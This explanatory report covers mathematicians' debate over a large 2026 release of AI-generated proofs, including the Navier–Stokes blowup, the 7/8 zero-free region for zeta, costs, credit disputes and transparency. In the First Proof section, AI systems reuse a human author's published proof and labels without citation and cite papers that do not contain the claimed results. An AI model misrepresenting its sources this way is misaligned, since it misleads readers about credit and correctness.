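# Mathematicians' debate over AI capabilities after OpenAI's October 2026 proof release

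## What had AI done in mathematics before October 2026, and what does a reader need to know?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published results on several hundred open problems in mathematics. The results came from an internal AI model that nobody outside the company could use at the time. OpenAI released about 720 manuscripts and sorted them into 372 result families, each built around one open problem.

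Since OpenAI released the proofs in October 2026, mathematicians have disagreed over whether they are correct, how much they show about AI's mathematical ability, and whether publishing them in bulk helped mathematics. The release also raises a security concern. Encryption depends on certain problems being hard, which nobody has proved, and a system that settles hundreds of old questions could in principle show that one of these problems is easy.

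Only eight months before OpenAI's proof release, AI systems had mixed results on a ten-question research exam. Readers need to know some terms to follow what happened in between.

### Some vocabulary

An open problem is a question to which nobody has published an answer. Many open problems are conjectures, statements that mathematicians have reason to believe but cannot yet prove. A proof is a chain of logical steps that leads from accepted facts to the statement and covers every case, so checking a billion examples is not a proof. A single counterexample, however, refutes a conjecture. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that it takes at least five smaller fifth powers to add up to a fifth power. In 1966 L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin ran a computer search and found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, which anyone can verify with a calculator. Few counterexamples are this easy to check. Often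 the object is infinite or enormous, and it takes a long proof to show that it has the claimed properties.

Human referees check proofs but sometimes miss errors. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer do part of the checking. A person or an AI writes the theorem and every step of its proof in Lean, and a program checks that each step follows by the rules of logic. Mathematicians call the translation a formalization, and a complete proof that the program accepts is a Lean certificate. The certificate shows that the proof is valid, but a person still has to check that the theorem written in Lean is the one in the paper, because a mistake in one definition can turn a hard statement into an easy one.

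Computer scientists sort problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a network's nodes can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. Finding such a colouring may be very hard, but checking one is easy. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give a polynomial-time method for everything in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. These classifications are asymptotic, meaning that they describe growth for very large inputs, and they may not show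 how hard a problem is at the sizes people use in practice.

Public-key cryptography gives each user two keys, one to publish and one to keep secret. Anybody can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the secret key can read it. RSA, the classic example, relies on multiplication being easier than factoring. Multiplying 53 by 61 on paper takes a few seconds, but finding those factors from 3,233 takes longer. A laptop can multiply two three-hundred-digit primes instantly, but no one has published a way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time. The belief that ordinary computers have no efficient way to do this is called a hardness assumption, because no one has proved it. It is separate from the assumption that NP-hard problems can't be solved efficiently, since nobody has shown that factoring is NP-hard. A large quantum computer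 would factor quickly, so cryptographers have designed post-quantum systems, many of them based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

### An exam that mathematicians set themselves

By early 2026, AI companies were using advanced mathematics to advertise their products, and some mathematicians wanted a test the companies did not run. Their project, First Proof, collects problems that came up in mathematicians' own research and whose proofs have never been public, so that no model can have read the answer.

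In the first round of First Proof, in February, the organisers posted ten problems and gave everyone a week to solve them. The rules barred people from helping the machines, but the organisers neither enforced the rules nor graded the answers. OpenAI thought an unreleased model might have solved five, but according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, its researchers had prompted the model along the way and had not kept clear transcripts. Howlett (2026) concluded soon afterwards, in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians".

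For the second round, the organisers ran the tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that they gave four systems 24 hours with ten problems and no human help. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The others were harnesses (programs that call public models and organise their work) from three academic teams, one at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, one at UCLA and one at Princeton. Thirty specialists then refereed 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor repairs. One system's approach to a problem about random differential equations differed from the human one and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math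 test yet* put the best model's score at six or seven correct.

The systems wrote out routine steps in great detail but gave little argument for the hard ones, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that did not contain the claim. Three systems solved one problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar case, and several solutions used his terms and even his labels without citing him. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a human who handed this in would have faced a charge of plagiarism.

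The exam was harder in one way than a random sample of research questions, because the organisers first tried the candidate problems on weaker models, and none of those models had solved any of the final ten. It was easier in another way, because every problem had a known proof of at most eight pages. The organisers admitted only systems built on publicly available models, which was the right rule for a test that others could check. But this meant that First Proof did not test the companies' in-house systems, which were already considerably more capable by the time the referees met in June.

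### An 80-year-old conjecture falls

AI systems had been solving some of the minor problems among the hundreds left by Paul Erdős, the Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Experts were lukewarm. Terence Tao of UCLA, who won the Fields Medal (the highest honour in mathematics) in 2006, compared AI to "a really clever student who has memorized everything for the test" but lacks deep understanding, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

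The unit-distance conjecture was a much more significant problem. It concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a suitably scaled grid gives somewhat more. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than the grid. In its usual form, the conjecture is that for any fixed ε above zero, however small, the number of pairs is less than n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. Refuting it requires showing that, for some fixed ε, arrangements exceed this limit for arbitrarily large n.

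In May 2026 OpenAI announced that, during an evaluation of an unreleased model, the model had disproved the conjecture. OpenAI called this the first time AI had "autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics", a claim Futurism quoted with some scepticism. Later work supports OpenAI's view that the result is important. By August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* listed five papers by other researchers that built on it. In one of them, Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov showed that the sum-product conjecture, a well-known statement about how many different sums and products a set of numbers must produce, is false for the real numbers.

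Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a list of unsolved problems for testing AI, summarized the situation as of July in *About FrontierMath*. It called the unit-distance result an "existence proof" that AI could make highly significant contributions. But nobody knew how often AI could do so, because companies announced their successes and there was no count of the attempts. Even the most impressive results had so far applied known techniques without developing new theory.

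### Ten results for about $2,000

On 1 August OpenAI published ten more. According to OpenAI, no one had made progress on the main result of any of these problems for at least a decade. The system was an early version of Astra, OpenAI's next major model. Staff used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and it then wrote a Lean certificate for each.

The results covered a wide range of problems. One tightened the limits on how densely equal balls can fill high-dimensional space. Another constructed a non-sofic group, a system of symmetries that finite permutations cannot approximate, settling a central question in group theory. A third resolved, in every dimension, Ehrhart's volume conjecture about the largest convex body whose centre of mass is its only interior grid point. The model also disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture that certain groups can be recovered from algebras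 built from them. The rest dealt with error-correcting codes, the difficulty of computing an algebraic quantity called the permanent, repeated quantum games, two families of problems about networks, and a lattice problem with some bearing on post-quantum cryptography.

The price attracted almost as much attention as the theorems. OpenAI wrote that the tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for) needed to solve "these problems" would cost roughly $2,000 at its public rates. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took this to mean under $2,000 per problem. OpenAI's sentence reads more naturally as the total for all ten, or about $200 each. Neither figure includes the cost of failures, as Willison pointed out at once.

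Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago who blogs as Persiflage (2026), passed on a rumour in *OpenAI, updated* that the team had tried about 500 problems to get its ten results. He could not vouch for the source, though the figure was about what he would have guessed. If the figure was right, the model solved about one problem in fifty. At $200 an attempt, the whole search would have cost about $100,000. That is cheap for ten results of this kind, but a model with that success rate is far from being able to answer any question it is given.

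A reader told Calegari that OpenAI was also said to have many unreleased results. Calegari replied that one could surely generate a huge number of results good enough for a reasonable journal, "if not necessarily a good to great journal".

### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous rather than made of molecules. Engineers and forecasters use them for aircraft, weather and blood flow. For about ninety years, nobody knew whether this description always remains valid or whether a flow that starts out smooth could reach infinite speed somewhere after a finite time. Mathematicians call this a blowup or a singularity. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, with a million dollars for each.

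The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them solves it. For versions A and B, the task is to prove that a fluid with no outside force on it always stays smooth. For C and D, it is to prove that smoothness can break down, and a smooth outside force is allowed. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof of C and D, with a Lean formalization. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth force. A vortex forms, spiraling inward and stretching out like spaghetti. It speeds up without limit as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite.

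The difficulty is keeping the force smooth. For almost any motion, one can use the equations to calculate the force that would produce it. But if the motion blows up, the force normally does too, and a blowup driven by an infinite force proves nothing. The proof needs a flow in which acceleration, pressure and viscosity all become enormous but cancel so exactly that the remaining force is smooth. It does not settle whether a fluid can blow up with no force at all. Even so, the result went against what experts had long assumed. "Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes," the mathematician Diego Córdoba told Quanta Magazine.

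OpenAI had been training the internal model behind the proof since 28 August, and described it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and set the new model to work on all the open ones. They ran many copies of the model, called agents, which could run code, read a stored version of the internet and write to each other. Nearly a hundred agents took about 50 hours to show that solutions to the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result to start from. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and finished about 88 hours after the first launch. It sent 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion tokens.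 The Lean work took another 17 hours. The New York Times estimated that the work likely cost millions of dollars.

The agents found the argument, but it took more than a single prompt and response. People chose the problem once the Euler result made it look promising, split the agents among the four versions, and passed useful ideas from one group to another.

Credit was also disputed. The rumour that prompted OpenAI's work concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival AI company, who had proved a blowup for the Euler equations with an outside force. OpenAI acknowledged their priority on that result and said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of OpenAI products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Scientific American reported that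 the Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, and that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI emphatically denied any influence.

### Mathematicians organise

Mathematicians had started to organise before any of these announcements. In September 2025, about sixty mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and others met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden to discuss the mechanization of mathematics. One complaint was secrecy. Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology told Scientific American that Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three competition problems, but the methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later.

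A working group from the meeting spent eight months on the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) and published it on 2 June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. The *Leiden Declaration* asked mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, to find and credit the earlier work that an AI's answer draws on, and to take full responsibility for correctness. It asked professional bodies to insist on peer-reviewed publication, with press releases and blog posts as a supplement at most. It asked governments to regulate the industry, pay for public computing and not "believe the hype". It asked companies that work with mathematicians to meet at least the standards that mathematicians expect of each other.

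Alper, Barany and colleagues wanted authorship credit to go only to humans. In its August announcement, OpenAI expressed deep respect for the declaration's signers but argued that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how it was produced.

The mood over the summer was uneasy. Coda Story reported that Jacob Tsimerman angered some colleagues in late July when he announced, a few hours after winning a Fields Medal, that he was joining OpenAI. Drew Sutherland of MIT told The Washington Post (2026) that some AI companies had chosen mathematics because it is a proxy for almost any work that takes a lot of intelligence.

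The unease turned into protest after the Navier–Stokes announcement. Three days later, on 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published a joint statement, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that language models could now solve major outstanding problems in many fields, but they objected to the race to solve such problems as a benchmark, with rushed announcements and inadequate citation. They argued that the purpose of solving a problem is to understand something. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the statement by 22 September.

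OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians preferred a body of their own, and OpenAI agreed. AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared on 21 September and named nine unpaid members, with the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton as host. The members included Edward Witten, Timothy Gowers, Nikhil Srivastava of First Proof, and Ulrike Tillmann, the vice-president of the International Mathematical Union. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Martin Hairer (2026) conceded that the companies could ignore the group or use it for publicity. But he had signed the medallists' statement calling on companies to address the problem, and he thought refusing the first chance to talk to one would be hypocritical.

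### What people expected at the start of October

The group's first task was to advise OpenAI on releasing "a large number of significant results". The same day, OpenAI disclosed in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics, at a pace that had surprised the company's own mathematicians. The advisory group published recommendations on 29 September. By then, anyone who followed the field closely knew that a big release was coming.

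They did not know which problems the release would cover or how much effort each had taken, and the available clues suggested more modest results than OpenAI released. According to the August rumour, there had been one success in fifty attempts. Calegari had guessed that the unreleased results would be publishable and mostly unremarkable. The one overwhelming result, Navier–Stokes, had taken thousands of agents, constant steering and probably millions of dollars, so it was reasonable to think such results were rare and expensive.

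The October release had 372 result families, more than three times the number OpenAI had mentioned two weeks earlier. OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Calegari changed his tone on 1 November, calling the release "a watershed in the history of mathematics" in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* (Calegari, 2026). In the next paragraph, he complained that the papers were atrociously written and that some were wrong.

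## What did OpenAI publish on 6 October, and how were the results produced?

OpenAI posted the results at 6 p.m. New York time in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The accompanying announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, is under 500 words long and doesn't name any theorems. The details are in the repository, and much of the early analysis came from people who spent the following days reading it.

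### The contents of the repository

OpenAI first posted 722 manuscripts in 372 result families, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). It withdrew three papers within two days, which probably explains why Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives the figure as 719. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to a result the company chose to publish.

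A family has about two manuscripts on average, and some manuscripts depend on others. One 62-page paper is about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. Its proof uses two other new results from the release, so a mistake in either could invalidate it.

According to OpenAI's own breakdown, reported in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the problem families (about 234) and solved special cases in another 27% (about 100). OpenAI claims some other kind of progress on the remaining 37 or so.

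A special case covers only part of the original question. For example, the Kakeya conjecture is about sets that contain a line segment in every direction, in any number of dimensions, and the October release includes a proof for four dimensions. Other results narrow down an answer without settling it. One family proves that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points exactly 1 apart always have different colours. Mathematicians already knew that seven are enough, so the minimum is now known to be six or seven. OpenAI could count this as partial progress on an old problem or as a full solution to the smaller problem of whether five colours are enough. It made such choices itself, and the percentages depend on them.

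Leech and colleagues also found that 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples. Most of the others were arguments about every object of a given kind.

The problems come from most of the large areas of mathematics, including number theory, algebraic geometry, topology and mathematical physics. In *OpenAI Math Collection* on 7 October, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) indexed the parts of the release closest to his own field. He listed 40 families in theoretical computer science, with 73 papers, and 37 in combinatorics (the study of finite arrangements), with 50 papers, which together make up about a fifth of all the families. He added 26 more from logic, quantum computing, probability and other areas. Some of the computer science problems resemble practical tasks, such as packing items into bins, scheduling jobs on three machines and measuring how much two strings of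 text differ. Others concern the limits of computation and aren't aimed at any application.

OpenAI reported advances related to three of the five Millennium Prize problems still open, including the Riemann hypothesis, but did not solve any of them.

The model seems to have produced at least some of the results quickly. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) linked to manuscripts in his blog post *The Mathocalypse*, and their file names contain dates from 23 September to 5 October. These dates could show when the model found a proof or only when it wrote the paper. Either way, OpenAI was still preparing manuscripts after the advisory group published its recommendations on 29 September.

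### One prompt to one agent

OpenAI says most of the results came from giving one prompt to one agent. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reported this as "almost all". For Navier–Stokes, the same model had run as thousands of agents, and people passed ideas between groups of agents. With a single prompt, nobody can give the model a hint halfway through, as OpenAI's researchers did in February's First Proof round.

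The prompt can still contain a lot of help. It might give only the conjecture and ask for a proof, or it might also suggest whether the conjecture is true or false, which papers to start from and what strategy to try. OpenAI published the prompts for ten results, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account of how little help the model had with the other 362 families.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, thought this account gave far too little detail. OpenAI had written that it used the "same procedure" with an unreleased model, and Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, replied that nobody outside the company knew what the procedure was. He wanted to know whether the model wrote each proof in one go and checked it in Lean afterwards, or revised it repeatedly using Lean until it passed. He asked because a system built around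 a proof checker might be useless in subjects without one.

The model seems to have usually written an ordinary proof first, as it had with Navier–Stokes. Well under half of the manuscripts came with a complete Lean certificate, and OpenAI promised to add more formalizations "as we obtain them". If the model had produced every proof in a loop with Lean, OpenAI would already have had a certificate for each one. Lean may still have played a large part in training the model, but OpenAI has not described the training.

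Marcus also complained that "we know nothing about the failure rate". He was mistaken, because OpenAI had published the number of problems attempted, which it had not done for the August results, as Willison (2026) pointed out. But that number doesn't include repeated runs on the same problem, so "one prompt to one agent" could describe a problem that OpenAI tried once, or the one successful run out of several.

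OpenAI says in the repository that the most celebrated result in the release, the 199-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, did not come from its standard procedure. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line, and the positions of these zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The model proved a weaker statement, that there are no zeros to the right of another line, at 7/8. Leech and colleagues infer that this proof needed far more computing than the others, which is plausible, but they are guessing. The result people most often cite as evidence of the model's ability therefore doesn't show what it can do with one prompt and a few hours.

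### Three hours of ChatGPT Pro

OpenAI says the average result used as much computing as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the version of its chatbot that spends longest on a question. The actual time may have differed, because a model that runs on more chips can do the same work sooner.

OpenAI did not give the three hours in tokens or dollars. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000, and stress that both ranges are very rough. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, costs $40 per million output tokens, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). At that price, 1 to 20 million tokens would cost $40 to $800, which is similar to their estimate.

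These figures cover only the successes, but OpenAI also had to pay for the 3,600 or so problems that led to nothing it published. If a failure cost as much as a success, the whole effort would have used between 4 and 80 billion tokens and cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each published family. Failures may well have cost more, since a model can stop early if it finds a proof but may otherwise run until it reaches its limit.

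Even the top of that range is less than the roughly 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents produced while working on the Navier–Stokes proof. If the estimates are roughly right, OpenAI used less computing to try 4,000 open problems than it had used on Navier–Stokes alone. That made it hard to keep believing that such results required large amounts of computing, at least for the many problems in the release that are well known to specialists but not to the public.

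OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement whether the three-hour average includes the quasi-Riemann proof. If it does, the proof can have used at most about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro, the total for all 372 results. That would be hundreds of times the average but still far below the scale of Navier–Stokes. If OpenAI left the proof out of the average, this limit doesn't apply.

### What OpenAI kept to itself

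OpenAI published more about this release than it had about earlier ones. Besides the manuscripts and Lean files, the repository includes the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the results, estimates of the computing used, and the number of problems attempted. It also includes a warning, which Fortnow repeats at the top of his index, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

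OpenAI held back the model, the other prompts and the full record of the model's reasoning, and it did not describe the model's design or training. Outsiders could check a proof but could not rerun the model on the same question. TechSpot reported that some mathematicians doubted whether they could build on the results without access to the model. The advisory group had asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, and OpenAI declined.

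Before a model of this kind answers, it writes a long working text called a chain of thought, in which it tries an approach, makes mistakes, notices some of them, gives up and starts again. If Leech and colleagues' estimate of 1 to 20 million tokens is right, the chain of thought for one result could be about seven to 150 novels long. Each of the ten summaries is a much shorter text that a person or another model made from one of these chains of thought.

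Anyone who shortens a text that much has to decide what matters. A summary may describe the model as having "considered a compactness argument and then turned to a sieve", which sounds like a person following a plan. The full text might show the same thing, or it might show two hundred approaches in no particular order, one of which happened to work. The difference bears on whether the model has something like mathematical judgement or is mainly very fast and persistent. The full text might also show the model recalling a paper that the manuscript does not cite, which could help with questions of credit. Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling these summaries "reasoning traces", and they are right, since a trace should record the steps themselves.

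Even the full text would not settle everything, because a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer. Historians of mathematics still learn a great deal from notebooks, which are incomplete in the same way, but there are none to read for these results.

AI companies have commercial reasons to keep prompts and full reasoning private, since a rival could copy a good prompt or train its own model on the reasoning. Those reasons are weaker for the prompts for 362 result families if, as OpenAI's account suggests, those prompts contained little beyond a statement of the problem.

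### The promises, two months later

In October, OpenAI set out a protocol for revising papers and said it would add formalizations. It promised better citations and clearer exposition in future releases. It was also looking for a way for the mathematical community to host the papers, in line with the advisory group's guidelines. It said it would pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes to help people understand major results produced by AI, and that it was "working to responsibly release the model that produced these results".

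OpenAI started on the revisions at once and keeps a public log of changes in the repository. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 repaired papers in addition to the three withdrawals. Anyone citing one of these papers can therefore check whether it has changed, which many mathematicians don't make possible for the drafts on their own web pages.

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI has kept its promise of workshops, because it gave no dates, places or sums of money and said only that it would share more "in the near future". There is no clear evidence that any workshops had taken place by early December, but two months is a short time to organise one, so it would be unfair to call the promise broken.

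For mathematicians who want to do this kind of work themselves, the model matters most, and there is a precedent for its release. OpenAI used an early version of Astra for the August results, then released the finished model to paying customers. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentioned the open problems that Astra had helped to solve. Aaronson expects the October model's abilities to reach anyone with a subscription to GPT or Anthropic's Claude in the same way.

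On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls it "our new frontier model for your hardest projects" and presents it mainly as a tool for professional work. That description could fit the October model under a product name, a smaller related model or something else, so it remains unclear whether OpenAI has kept its most important promise. If a mathematician gives Astra one of the ten published prompts and Astra fails, she can't tell whether the October model succeeded by luck or whether she is using a different model.

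## Which results did mathematicians argue about most?

Most of the discussion in October was about a handful of the 372 result families. The best known are a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a proof that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in fractions, and a proof that random coin flips do not let a computer with very little memory solve more problems.

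### Zeros of the zeta function

For a number s greater than 1, the zeta function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …, which is about 1.64 when s = 2. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and so correspond to points on a plane. A zero is a point where the function equals 0. Mathematicians call the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on trivial because they are completely understood. All the others lie in the critical strip, the vertical band of points whose real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that these all lie on the line up the middle of the strip, where the real part is 1/2.

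Number theorists care about the zeros because they affect how the primes are distributed. A smooth formula, the logarithmic integral, estimates how many primes there are below x. The true count wobbles around this estimate, and Riemann found that each zero adds one wave to the wobble. A zero with real part σ adds a wave whose height grows roughly like x^σ, so zeros further to the right can cause larger errors in the estimate.

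Mathematicians have known since 1896 that no zeros lie on the right-hand edge of the strip. They could also rule out zeros close to the edge, but only in a region that narrows higher up the strip, so as far as anyone could prove, zeros might have come arbitrarily close to the edge.

OpenAI's model proved that the strip contains no zeros to the right of the line 7/8. Zeros in the strip come in pairs that mirror each other across the middle line, so there are none to the left of 1/8 either. Leech and colleagues point out that this clears a quarter of the strip, and that nobody had previously cleared a band of any fixed width.

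There are about 1.84 × 10^22 primes below 10^24. With the line at 7/8, the error in the smooth estimate is at most about (10^24)^(7/8) = 10^21, or about 5% of the count, leaving aside logarithmic factors. Under the full Riemann hypothesis, the error is at most about (10^24)^(1/2) = 10^12, so the estimate is right to about ten digits. Mathematicians have counted these primes exactly, and the estimate is off by only about 17 billion.

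For values of x that a computer can reach, the 7/8 bound is much weaker than what people already know from counting. It is useful because it covers every x and gets relatively better as x grows. Each time x gains eight digits, the estimate is guaranteed to have roughly one more correct digit. The earlier bounds also improved, but more slowly than any fixed power of x.

The theorem also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in particular sequences, such as numbers ending in 7. It rules out Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros of these functions extremely close to 1. Number theorists had to allow for such zeros in their theorems for about a century.

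One consequence is a conjecture by Ivan Vinogradov about the remainders of square numbers. Dividing the square numbers by 23 gives remainders that include 1, 2, 3 and 4 but not 5. Vinogradov conjectured that the first missing remainder for a prime p is smaller than any fixed positive power of p, such as p^0.01, once p is large enough. The best earlier bound was about p^0.15.

Leech and colleagues rate the theorem's practical value at zero. It removes the need for randomness in some algorithms, such as a well-known test for whether a number is prime, but the random versions are already fast. But in *A brief digest of some new OpenAI results*, which Leech and colleagues quote, Calegari wrote that nobody had expected to see a partial result this strong without a proof of the full hypothesis.

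### How the 7/8 proof works, and what people did with it

The proof uses the Möbius function, which is 0 for any number divisible by a square such as 4 or 9. For other numbers, it is +1 if the number of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd. If the +1s and −1s cancel enough that their running total up to x never gets much above x^(7/8), then zeta has no zeros to the right of 7/8.

Nobody knew how to prove that much cancellation for this one sum. According to *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey of 38 of the result families, the model put the sum into a large family of similar sums, each weighted by a pattern related to sixth powers. The cubic theta function has a symmetry that turns these patterns into ones related to squares, for which number theorists already had sharper estimates. Xie relied on AI readings of the manuscripts and did not certify any proofs, but *Improved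 zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) goes through the same argument in detail and describes it in much the same way.

The first stage of the argument rules out zeros to the right of 11/12. The second supposes that there is a zero to the right of 7/8 and uses the first stage to derive a contradiction. The final line is at 11/12 − ℓ/4, where ℓ measures how much of the sum the proof sets aside for specially chosen prime factors. The model took ℓ = 1/6, which gives 7/8.

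Liu's paper is dated 10 October, four days after the release. Liu noticed that the model's choice of ℓ left a little slack. Raising ℓ by 1/10,000 moves the line to 0.874975, and adjusting the other parameters as well moves it to about 0.874957. In the example above, that lowers the error bound by about 0.2%, which hardly justifies 70-odd pages. More usefully, Liu also proves that no choice of parameters can do better with the estimates the method uses. So 7/8 is close to the limit of this method and has no other special significance. Going further would take better estimates.

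Others extended the theorem to more functions. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) covers relatives of the zeta function in larger number systems. It cites similar work by D. Cureton and J. Thorner for the company Axiom Math. That work came with a Lean formalization in mid-October.

*A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) is a follow-up that does not rely on OpenAI's proof. The constant equals 0 if the Riemann hypothesis is true and is positive if it is false. Mathematicians had already shown that it is at most 0.2. The paper lowers this bound to 0.13963 on the assumption that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part beyond 7/8. Its author had not examined OpenAI's proof or its formalization, so the theorem states this as an assumption.

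*Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) is more hostile. It opens with a list of reasons for caution, including that some commentators did not even realise that the zeros are symmetric about the middle line. The title fits the 7/8 theorem because neighbouring eighth powers near a large number x are about 8x^(7/8) apart, which is roughly the longest gap between primes that the new bound allows. But A. E. Ingham proved in 1937 that there is always a prime between sufficiently large neighbouring cubes, which are much closer together than eighth powers. The 7/8 theorem therefore gives nothing new about gaps between large primes.

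A November paper, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026), proves a weaker result by a different route. It uses the number system that contains the square root of −1, where OpenAI's proof uses the square root of −3. It puts the line at 599/600, which counts as a quasi-Riemann hypothesis because any fixed line short of 1 does. But its error bound for the number of primes below 10^24 is about 9 × 10^23, which is larger than the number itself. The author supplied the idea, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, and the author then improved it. This is a rare case of someone getting a second proof from a publicly available model.

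For zeta itself, all these bounds were out of date within weeks. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's models (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). The line is now at 1/2, where it can't move any further, and the de Bruijn–Newman constant is 0. The October theorem may still be useful for some Hecke L-functions, which are related to zeta, because the usual statement of the generalized hypothesis doesn't include all of them.

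### The Unique Games Conjecture

A unique game has a network and a set of labels, say the numbers 1 to 100. Each connection in the network has a rule that pairs off the labels at its two ends, so that if one end has label 12, the other must have label 47. The task is to label the nodes so that as many rules as possible hold. Computer scientists call the game unique because the label at one end leaves only one choice for the other.

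If some labelling satisfies every rule, it is easy to find. You guess the label of one node and follow the rules from there to the rest of the network. If you reach a contradiction, you try another label for the first node, and you need at most 100 attempts. This stops working if even the best labelling breaks 1% of the rules, because one broken rule near the start can make all the labels that follow wrong.

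In 2002 Subhash Khot, then a doctoral student, conjectured that this second case is extremely hard. He proposed that, with enough labels, it is NP-hard even to distinguish networks where some labelling satisfies 99% of the rules from networks where no labelling satisfies more than 1%. He conjectured the same for any other pair of percentages, however close to 100 and 0.

The conjecture became famous because of what it implies about approximation. The Max-Cut problem is to split a network's nodes into two groups so that as many connections as possible run between the groups. In a triangle, for example, at most two of the three connections can. Finding the best split of a large network is NP-hard, so people settle for a good one. If you assign each node to a group by coin toss, half the connections run between the groups on average.

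In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method, based on semidefinite programming. If the best split cuts 1,000 connections, theirs is guaranteed to cut about 878 on average. Nobody has improved on that guarantee in thirty years. But the best proof of hardness only ruled out guarantees above about 941, so a method with a guarantee between 878 and 941 might have existed.

By 2005 Khot and others had shown that there isn't one if the Unique Games Conjecture is true and some problems in NP have no fast solution. Later work reached similar results for a very large class of problems. As Aaronson explains, the conjecture implies that doing even slightly better than semidefinite programming is NP-hard for a range of optimization tasks.

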